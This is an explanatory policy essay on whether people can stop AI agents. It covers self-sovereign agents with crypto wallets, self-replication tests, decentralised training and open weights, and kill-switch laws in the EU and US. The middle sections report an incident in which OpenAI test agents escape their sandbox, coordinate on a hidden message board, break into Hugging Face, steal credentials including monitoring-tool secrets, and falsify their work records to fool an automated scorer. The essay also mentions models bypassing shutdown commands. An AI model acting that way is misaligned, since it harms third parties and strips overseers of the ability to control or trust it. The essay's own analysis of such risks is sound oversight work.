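In the second, Black and colleagues tested whether models could copy themselves to outside computers. The models succeeded at many of the separate tasks but could not complete the whole process, and they had particular trouble with customer identity checks. The tests date from 2025, before the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). They provide little evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

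The trouble agents have with identity checks is encouraging, since a business can keep asking for identification however capable models become. But the checks help only if most providers make them, and some sellers of computing accept cryptocurrency from customers without verifying their identity. An agent might also get help from a person. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world.

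They suggest making copying harder by watching for unusual patterns in how automated customers rent computers, adding costs to fully automated transactions, and requiring a human to take part in sensitive ones. They also argue that control by cloud companies and governments can affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. Even if that is true, how common the agents are matters a great deal to defenders. In the example above, a team that can remove 125 copies a day would have little trouble with fifty.

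### Is there anyone who can end such an agent?

Hu and Rong think there may be nobody who can stop an AI agent that holds its own keys. In their view, a court could order the owner of a machine, the validators or the original developer to stop it, but none of them could obey.

Allen and colleagues call it a common misconception that a wallet makes an agent independent. Like Hu and Rong, they separate autonomy from resistance to shutdown, and they argue that a wallet adds to neither. A wallet only lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, which ordinary financial services can also offer, and whoever runs the agent's server can still turn it off.

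The same survey also describes "unstoppable autonomous agents", meaning agents that cannot be shut down, as an emerging danger, and calls for research on how to detect and stop them on decentralised networks. Somebody might build one on purpose, or an agent might escape from a restricted environment and copy itself. This is consistent with the point about wallets, because an agent that can move to a new server no longer depends on the old one.

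The evidence mostly suggests that people can still stop the agents built so far. A game developer told Hu and colleagues that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access", meaning their connections to other companies' services. Two other interviewees thought people could disable agents by withdrawing such support. Truth Terminal depended on Twitter, and even Spore.fun has a condition under which its servers stop running an agent.

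Hu and Rong also make too much of the fact that hosts cannot see inside an enclave. Hosts can unplug a machine without knowing what it is doing, but they cannot single out one agent to stop. If a court orders a thousand hosts to stop a particular agent, none of them may know whether it is on their machine. They could stop it by turning off every enclave they run, but that would also stop the work of customers who had done nothing wrong.

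People trying to stop an agent may have to look for it more than once. One developer told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not start again somewhere else. Somebody may have kept a copy of its code, memory or keys, so even the people who shut it down might not be certain they had succeeded.

### Harm that continues without the agent

Marino and Juels ask what changes when an agent holds cryptocurrency instead of money in a bank. (Juels also co-edited the survey that warns of unstoppable agents.) A bank knows its customers and can halt a payment or freeze an account. The paper's main example is an agent that someone tells to increase its holdings and that responds by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The authors identify three new sources of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity:

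- Autonomy: there may be no bank or other party able to block the agent's transactions or undo them.
- Anonymity: investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or to tell whether an agent or a person is behind it.
- Automaticity: a smart contract pays as soon as its conditions are met, so suppliers and accomplices will work for the agent without having to trust it or know what it is.

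The paper's argument about autonomy is too sweeping. It states that nobody can ever freeze an account on a blockchain or reverse a transaction, but Sui's validators froze the money stolen from Cetus, and Arbitrum's council moved ether out of the Kelp thieves' account. The paper also mentions exceptions, including contracts with built-in escape hatches, and notes that exchanges, companies that hold keys for customers and stablecoin issuers can all intervene. A fairer version of the argument would be that an agent can choose a blockchain, a token and an exchange where nobody is likely to intervene.

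Automaticity is more troubling, because shutting down an agent does not shut down the contracts it has created. If the pyramid scheme has no pause function, it can keep taking people's money after the agent is gone. In the worst case described, an agent uses a smart contract to offer a reward for a crime, and somebody collects it long after defenders have stopped the agent.

Defenders can intervene at the oracle, the service that tells a smart contract whether the crime has happened. The contract needs an oracle because it has no direct access to outside information. Allen and colleagues suggest that oracles which use AI models to judge such questions should refuse requests that look dangerous. The danger may not be clear from the question alone, since checking whether a news article mentions a red balloon seems harmless. The oracle would have to examine the contract that sent the question.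 This would not help if criminals set up their own oracle.

Most of the safeguards Marino and Juels propose limit the agent itself. Its wallet could have a spending cap or require a second signature, and any contract it creates could include a kill switch. Stablecoin issuers could ask for proof that a person has approved an unusual payment. Allen and colleagues add automatic circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. They consider circuit breakers more useful than a reputation system, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm.

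Any safeguard that lets a person intervene restores some of the control that the agents' supporters wanted to remove. Hu and colleagues observe that a kill switch defeats the purpose of an agent that nobody has to trust. But there are options between giving one person a switch and giving nobody any control. The Spore.fun developer who described the kill switch also said that his company offers a single key, several signatures or a vote as ways to control who can update an agent. Builders of smart contracts face the same choices with upgrade keys. An agent's builders have to choose before it receives its money, because afterwards nobody may be able to add a limit.

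## Where the model runs: the OpenAI agents of July 2026 and AI on scattered computers

It might be impossible for anyone to shut down an AI agent that has its own keys and rented machines. But the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test that OpenAI ran on computers it controlled, so OpenAI could shut them down at any time. It began doing so on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut them off.

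### The break-in

OpenAI wanted to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI turned off some safeguards so they would not mask the models' abilities. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other.

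The agents could fetch software through a shared server. According to OpenAI, they found that they could leave messages for each other there, and that flaws in the server let them reach the internet. Tasks that may have had no solution contributed to this behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198.

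*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It examines the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

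The agents already had a way to work out the hidden data without solving the tasks. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their work and disqualify them for cheating, and hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the cheat would have worked without any break-in.

| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
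|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent confidential data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
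| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and blocks the test completely |

OpenAI's alert came eleven and a half days after the agents first reached the internet, and the company's staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later. These times come from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to study how the agents behaved but not how the company responded.

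Hugging Face's own timeline starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' use of other organisations' computers to get into Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions up to the afternoon of 13 July.

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). By then the attack had weakened. A large share of the agents' runs had ended around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, though they do not know why.

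Nobody could fully reverse what had happened. Stolen passwords can be replaced, but the agents had also copied private data and source code, and had put some of the data in public places.

### Why OpenAI could stop them

The agents had no leader whose removal would have ended their cooperation. The most prominent coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others took on a similar role as the attack on Hugging Face grew.

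Cutting the agents' communications had also failed once. On 5 July, before the attack, OpenAI took the shared server offline because agents had gained administrator access to it. A rebuilt version came online early the next day with the known flaws blocked. Within three days, agents had found a new way onto the internet and set up another message board.

In this respect the agents resembled a peer-to-peer botnet. But a botnet's computers belong to thousands of different people, whereas all of these agents depended on a model running on machines that OpenAI controlled. The agents also ran programs on other organisations' computers, including small programs that waited for further commands. Those programs did not contain the model, so without OpenAI's machines nothing would have worked out the next command.

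OpenAI's table of key events lists thefts of credentials, code and data but no theft of the model's weights. If an agent had copied the weights to a computer elsewhere and run the model there, OpenAI would have had to find that computer and persuade its owner to turn it off.

Stopping the model inside OpenAI took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down everything using models from the research model's family and had secured the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. A company can only switch off the copies it knows about, and OpenAI found the last one ten days after the first alert.

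Some of the activity on 19 July came from agents running on a different internal model. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had stored on the shared server, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff therefore had to do more than end the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

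OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The shutdown mostly disrupted the company's own research, because on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

The shutdown might have been harder if the agents had tried to prevent it. Less than three hours after the alert on 19 July, they obtained 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They had also learned to falsify parts of the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied contained such changes. These changes were aimed at the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The incident is therefore good evidence that a company can stop agents that are not resisting it, but much weaker evidence that it can stop agents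 that are.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had the power to stop the agents throughout, and several chances to use it:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was not required.
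- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the shared server. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

OpenAI was also slow to connect the attack with its own test. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned the truth three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among files its agents had left online. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

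Elem and Talmon time an intervention from the first credible alert. OpenAI began stopping its agents five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, or 22 days after the alert of 27 June, depending on which counts as the first credible one. The June alert seems the fairer choice, because staff had by then identified both the test and the message board. Stopping the agents that day would have come two weeks before they got into Hugging Face. Shutdown bills followed the incident, but OpenAI could already shut its agents down.

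If events move fast enough, people who don't notice them can be as unable to act as people who have no means to. The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. All of that could happen between one morning's check of the alerts and the next.

### Training a model over slow connections

OpenAI's control depended on having both the weights and the machines. A capable model could end up outside that kind of control in two ways without anybody stealing it. People with separate computers could train it together, so that no company ever had all the machines, or a company could train it and publish the weights.

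The first is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging data during training. They process a batch of text, calculate a small correction to every weight, combine their corrections and then start on the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says the chips update each other several times a second. Inside a data centre, special cables make this possible. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*, a post by a company that develops training over the internet, estimates that ordinary internet connections are roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than these cables.

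Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights. If $P$ is the number of weights, $b$ the number of bits used for each correction and $s$ the speed of the connection in bits per second, one exchange of corrections takes

$$t = \frac{2Pb}{s}$$

The factor of two covers sending and receiving. With 32 bits per correction and a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits per second, each exchange takes about eight days. Training DeepSeek v3 took about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years at that speed.

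Developers have found ways to send much less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains a separate copy of the model for many steps before combining the results with everyone else's. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. For DeepSeek v3, that would reduce the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470, and sending the data would take about ten years. Rounding each correction to the model from 32 bits to 4 would cut the data to an eighth and the time to about 16 months. Participants can also send only the largest corrections, or keep training while the data is being sent.

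These savings make training less efficient, because copies of the model that train separately diverge. The loss grows with the number of participants, and going from one to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a data centre to reach the same result, though nobody has tested this at such a scale.

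DiLoCo also requires each participant to have enough memory for the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. Pluralis avoids this by splitting the model between machines, and has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on volunteers' computers.

### The largest runs so far

| Model | Organiser | Weights | How the run worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Participants exchanged corrections every 100 steps |
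| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | More than 800 participants generated practice answers to improve an existing model |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis | 8 billion | Each participant held part of the model |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Participants trained it over Nous's Psyche network |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Participants trained it over Bittensor, a blockchain network |

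Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest completed decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B was still in training then. *Templar's Exit*, a commentary on the project by Own Your Mind, gives the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, as 67.1%. Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size from 2023, scored 65.6%. On that test, the largest decentralised run had caught up with a big company's model from almost three years earlier.

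Each participant in that run needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Few sellers and cloud companies can supply such equipment, so participants who have it are much easier to trace than people with a gaming computer.

The gap with the largest companies is closing. Epoch AI found that the computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the biggest models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and closing it would take

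$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(20/5)} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI puts it at five and a half years, which would be in 2031, but doubts that the growth can last. It considers two precedents for how much computing a scattered network might attract. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train one of today's largest models. From these, Epoch AI infers that decentralised training runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold.

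It expects that to take three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, even the upper figure would take less than three years to reach, so growth would stop well before the five years needed to catch up. Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised training will not reach the frontier this decade therefore looks somewhat stronger than its own figures suggest.

That conclusion is only partly reassuring, because a model doesn't need to be the best to cause harm, and 5,000 times the computing of the largest runs in 2025 would exceed what went into Grok 4. Governments that want to limit what people can train have mostly looked to data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that data centres are an attractive target because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. A network of small contributors would be harder to detect and would have many owners.

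Large companies are also planning to spread training over several sites, but their reason is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, because no single place could easily supply the 10 gigawatts it would need. Such a run would still have one owner, who could stop it with an instruction to each site.

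### Who could halt Bittensor

Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, shows that even a run with many owners may depend on a few people. It has its own blockchain and pays participants in its token, TAO, for contributing to AI projects known as subnets.

In July 2024, a thief emptied some users' wallets with a fake version of Bittensor's software. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the theft began at 7:06 pm UTC on 2 July, and the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, noticed unusual transfers twenty minutes later. At 7:41 pm it put the network's validators behind a firewall, so nothing could connect to the blockchain and all transactions stopped.

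The foundation took fifteen minutes to respond after noticing the theft, about half the typical time for key holders in Elem and Talmon's cases, and did not need a vote. The thief had still taken about $8 million, though Manifold, a company that helped with the response, reports in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) that it and another team trapped some of the money.

The halt affected everyone who used the network, including people whose wallets were safe. According to ChainCatcher's *OpenTensor Foundation* (2024), the foundation was still working on 5 July to restore normal operation.

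Control of Bittensor was still disputed in April 2026, when Covenant AI left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that three people jointly held the keys for upgrading the network. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and had cut off payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Steeves denied having the power to cut off payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

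The dispute leaves it unclear how much Steeves can do alone. There is stronger evidence that a small group controls Bittensor, since index.vn reports that the network's own governance documents give control to employees of the foundation, alongside a senate.

Halting the blockchain may not stop an AI model. It stops the payments, and most participants would presumably stop contributing expensive machines soon afterwards. But participants own the computers and could keep training without pay or move to another network. Halting the blockchain also does not delete weights that participants have already saved.

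### Weights that anyone can download

Scattered training would matter less if the weights stayed private, but many developers publish theirs, including companies that train in their own data centres. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them. It can delete the original page, change the licence or ask other sites to remove their copies, but the downloaded files remain, and the model can run without a connection to its developer.

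Running a model also takes far less equipment than training it. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights:

$$\text{memory in bytes} \approx \text{number of weights} \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Covenant-72B needs about 144 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces this to about 36 gigabytes, which a powerful personal computer has enough memory for, but makes the model slightly less accurate. DeepSeek v3 would need about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in a single server. Users need some extra memory for the text the model is processing, but they don't need a fast link to anyone else's computer.

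Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack. The company first tried closed models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines and helped staff do in hours what would usually take days. One reader commented that four of Nvidia's small Spark desktop computers are enough to run it for such work. The claim is unverified, but it suggests that a small business could afford the equipment.

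The same independence from a provider would help an attacker. While investigating, Hugging Face did not know whether the agents were using a closed model or an open one with its safeguards removed. If the model had been open, Hugging Face could still have fixed the flaws and removed the agents from its systems, but no company could have cut off access to the weights, as OpenAI did. Defenders would have had to find the machines running the model and remove copies faster than anyone with another copy could start new ones, as with self-sovereign agents.

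Open models still trail the strongest closed ones, so the public may not yet have a model that could repeat the July attack. This gives companies time to repair their systems, but perhaps not much. OpenAI expects outsiders to gain similar capabilities and calls deliberate attacks by groups of agents a credible near-term threat. Epoch AI also expects models trained on decentralised networks to trail the frontier by less than their small share of computing power would suggest, because training methods and hardware keep getting more efficient.

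Hardware would still limit the size of such an attack. A single server can run an agent, but running hundreds of them for days takes many expensive chips, which an attacker would have to buy, rent or hijack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits in six days, mostly to have AI models read through what the agents had done. Suppliers can notice a customer renting computing on that scale and cut off the service, even if the weights are on thousands of disks.

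## Laws that require an off switch and laws that reward having none

OpenAI could shut down its agents in July 2026 because it ran them on its own computers, not because a law required it to keep an off switch. The European Union has required an off switch for one kind of smart contract since September 2025, and members of the US Congress want to require one for the largest AI models. Other laws and bills encourage the opposite by setting lighter rules for systems that nobody controls.

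### The stop function in the EU Data Act

The Data Act mainly governs who may use data from connected products such as cars and factory machines. Its Article 36 applies to smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. For example, a carmaker might sell a chain of garages access to fault reports through a smart contract that unlocks each month's data when the payment arrives. The article does not cover exchanges, lending services or mixers, so it would not have applied to The DAO, Balancer or Tornado Cash.

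Whoever sells an application that uses such a contract must make sure the contract complies. If there is no seller, the duty falls on anyone whose business involves deploying the contract for others. Whoever has this duty must also assess the contract themselves and sign a declaration that it meets the requirements.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these requirements include access controls, records of transactions and code, consistency with the data-sharing agreement, and safe termination or interruption. The last requires a way to "terminate the continued execution of transactions". The contract must contain functions that can reset or stop it, mainly to prevent it from running again by accident, but it doesn't need a way to undo what it has already done.

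Blockchain developers objected that unchangeable contracts could not meet this requirement. Taylor Wessing explains that letting particular people suspend a contract or giving them privileged access could undermine the immutability and decentralisation that some blockchains exist to provide.

The objection is right about contracts that give nobody special powers, but fixed code can still include a stop function. Balancer's older pools had a pause function that worked, without any change to the code, until it expired. A contract could also stop automatically on the date the data-sharing agreement ends, although it is unclear whether that alone would satisfy Article 36. Contracts written with neither a stop function nor an upgrade key cannot comply, and their sellers would have to replace them.

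### The proposal to delete Article 36

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing these requirements as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules for digital businesses. According to Taylor Wessing, one reason was that few companies use smart contracts to share data, and those that do are mostly experimenting. Companies had also complained that the law did not clearly define terms such as "robustness" and "access control" or set common standards for them. Another reason was that the requirements conflict with immutability.

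The complaint about definitions is the strongest of these reasons, because a seller who has to sign a declaration needs to know what to test. The small number of users is a weaker reason, because although few people would notice if the requirements disappeared, the requirements also burden few people now.

Law firms describe the proposal differently. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that it replaces the requirements with a link to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Under either description, the proposal would remove the present duty to build in a stop function. Sellers currently use harmonised standards to show that they meet a legal requirement, so a standard would have much less force without that requirement.

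Article 36 remains law while negotiations continue. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, as still open to change. Deleting the article may meet little resistance. Taylor Wessing found that people had largely welcomed the attempt to simplify the data laws, and that most of the controversy was about privacy and AI.

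A separate omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It does not change Article 36, but it delays a different off-switch rule in the EU's AI Act. That rule requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The rules for high-risk systems now start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

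### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two bills in the US Congress would require off switches for advanced AI models.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Senator John Kennedy (Republican) |
| Who must have a switch | Large companies that offer a very expensive model to others | Companies that sell advanced models in the United States |
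| Who decides to use it | The company, or the Department of Homeland Security by ordering the company to act | The company |
| Progress | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Kennedy's attempt to speed it through the Senate failed on 16 September 2026 |

The House bill is H.R. 9917. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents it as a reaction to the OpenAI incident, which the company had disclosed two days before. However, the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the sponsors had apparently written the bill before the public knew about the incident.

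The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company if it operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, offers that system to others, for instance as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could leave out a new model in its first year, because it earned nothing the year before. Whether it does largely depends on whether a new version counts as a separate system. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could close the gap.

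The department would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. The companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

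The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these things had happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
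- The model hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Under the bill's text, a model that hid an action from a monitoring tool could be subject to an order even if it had harmed nobody, although Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the orders as a response to a model that causes catastrophic harm. The broader wording lets the department act early, but it also gives officials a lot of discretion, since AI models often do things their developers did not intend. The main limit is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

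A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. After carrying out the order, the company must confirm this, and officials then check, inspecting its premises if necessary. It must also preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown would not destroy the model.

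Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than comply. The department could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

### Whether it would have helped in July

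The bill might not have applied to the OpenAI incident, because the incident began in a test. OpenAI could argue that the exception for structured testing covered the whole incident. The government could reply that the test no longer contained the agents once they had broken into another company. The bill defines "red-teaming", a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, but does not define the wider category of "other structured testing". Lawmakers could settle this by limiting the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test.

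Even a clear answer would have changed little in July, because OpenAI had an off switch but was slow to use it. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, so the requirement does not help when a company has not understood what it is seeing.

A model that prevents its own shutdown is a harder case. NDTV Profit describes controlled experiments in which AI systems altered or bypassed simulated shutdown commands to finish a task. It also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that a superintelligent system could persuade its operators not to switch it off. The House bill treats sabotage of a shutdown as grounds for an emergency order, but the order would go to the company whose switch had failed. A useful switch would therefore have to work even when the model tries to block it. The bill leaves such details to the department, which would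 also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down.

Another objection, from NDTV Profit, is that modern models run across many data centres, so a shutdown in one country may leave copies running in others. This matters less when a single company controls all the data centres.

### What happened to Kennedy's bill

Kennedy said his bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the developer, not the government, would be responsible for using it. This avoids giving officials power over private companies, but it relies on a company to switch off its own product in an emergency, possibly at great expense.

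On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to move the bill forward. Senator Rand Paul objected. He feared that an open-ended rule would affect AI throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused the proposal because another study could cause more delay.

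NDTV Profit later wrote that the Senate proposal "was rejected", which is misleading. One senator's objection blocks a request for unanimous consent, so the outcome does not show how a majority would have voted. The Senate can still take up the bill until the current Congress ends in January 2027.

That may not be enough time. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported before the attempt that none of three AI proposals in Congress had a date for a vote. The chance to pass AI legislation before November's elections had essentially gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the only bill with a chance before 2027 was a different one, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing.

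Rep. Ted Lieu still wants Congress to pass the House bill this year. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, he compares it to crash testing for cars and argues that it would not slow anyone down, because companies could build their models as they liked. That may be true for a company that runs its model on its own servers, whose existing controls could meet much of the requirement, but it is less true for a company that wants to publish its model's weights.

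### Models on other people's computers

Lieu says the House bill, as written, does not affect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He calls them a difficult problem because the company that releases a model cannot fix other people's copies, but he has not ruled out including such models in an alert system later.

The bill's text is a little broader than his description. It makes no explicit exception for open-weight models, and it covers companies that operate a model for others, whoever developed it. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting somebody else's open-weight model could therefore have to build a switch for its own service. But the switch would not affect a copy on a university's server or on a network of privately owned machines. The bill exempts anyone who operates a model or makes it available only for personal, academic or non-commercial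 use.

Kennedy's bill has a similar problem. A company that gives its weights away may not be "selling" a model. Even if it is, it cannot switch off copies on computers it doesn't control. A literal requirement that every advanced model have a kill switch would effectively ban publishing weights, or publishing them without a built-in lock, which users could probably remove.

The House bill gives companies a mild incentive to give up control. A company that hosts its model has to maintain a switch, report incidents and obey orders, while one that only publishes the weights may have none of these duties. Few companies would give up $500 million in revenue just to avoid these duties, but a company that already planned to publish would have one more reason to do so. Homeland Security could reduce this incentive when it updates the definitions, because the bill requires it to consider how companies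 release their weights.

### Lighter rules for systems without a controlling party

Financial law creates a stronger incentive of this kind. A company that runs a crypto exchange in the EU needs a licence under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied in full since December 2024. Its preamble excludes services "provided in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". A developer who can show that nobody runs an exchange may therefore avoid the cost of getting a licence and following its rules.

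The exemption is hard to rely on. The regulation does not define "fully decentralised", and it still applies when only part of a service is decentralised. And the exemption is in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create rules of its own. Still, the regulation covers services that a person controls directly or indirectly, so a developer with an upgrade key would find it harder to claim the exemption than one who had destroyed the key.

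In the United States, the House of Representatives passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. Senators then drafted their own versions instead. The House version regulates a "mature blockchain system" more lightly, defining it as one "not controlled by any person or group of persons under common control". No one may have the power to single-handedly change how the system works, or to direct 20% or more of the votes on it. Until a network qualifies, the people behind its token must keep publishing information about it, and insiders face limits on selling their tokens.

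Suppose the founder of an exchange has a key that can pause trading. The key could save customers' money during a theft, but under these tests it is evidence that the founder controls the exchange, even if no theft has occurred. Destroying the key would help the founder with the regulator but remove the means to stop a theft.

Sharing the key may be a better answer, at least under the House bill. Arbitrum's Security Council has a lot of power, but voters elect its members and no single person directs them, so they may not count as a group "under common control". If regulators read the test this way, it rewards developers for spreading the power to intervene among independent people. It rewards them for abolishing that power if regulators treat any group that can act quickly as a controlling party. The EU's phrase "without any intermediary" points more towards rewarding abolition.

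Court decisions such as the *Van Loon* ruling on Tornado Cash can also encourage developers to give up control, though doing so is not a complete defence, as the Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev shows. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep a key, since some customers will prefer an exchange that can stop a thief. The laws may therefore sway some developers without determining what most of them decide.

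### Identities for agents that nobody owns

Shutdown laws need a company to receive the order, and a self-sovereign agent may have no company behind it. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, proposes a different approach in an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, written after the OpenAI incident. He thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that today's strongest models may already have the abilities such agents need. Some well-funded people have told him they intend to release groups of them.

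Ball opposes a complete ban. Some self-sovereign agents might do useful, lawful work, and he argues that shutting all of them out of the legitimate economy would push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made some of the harms of the drug trade worse.

The analogy is only partly convincing. It concerns agents that already exist and need an income, but a ban could also target the people who release them, who can be identified, fined and imprisoned. Ball himself thinks that deliberately releasing such agents may one day be a crime. A law against releasing them could make them rarer without barring the remaining ones from earning money legally.

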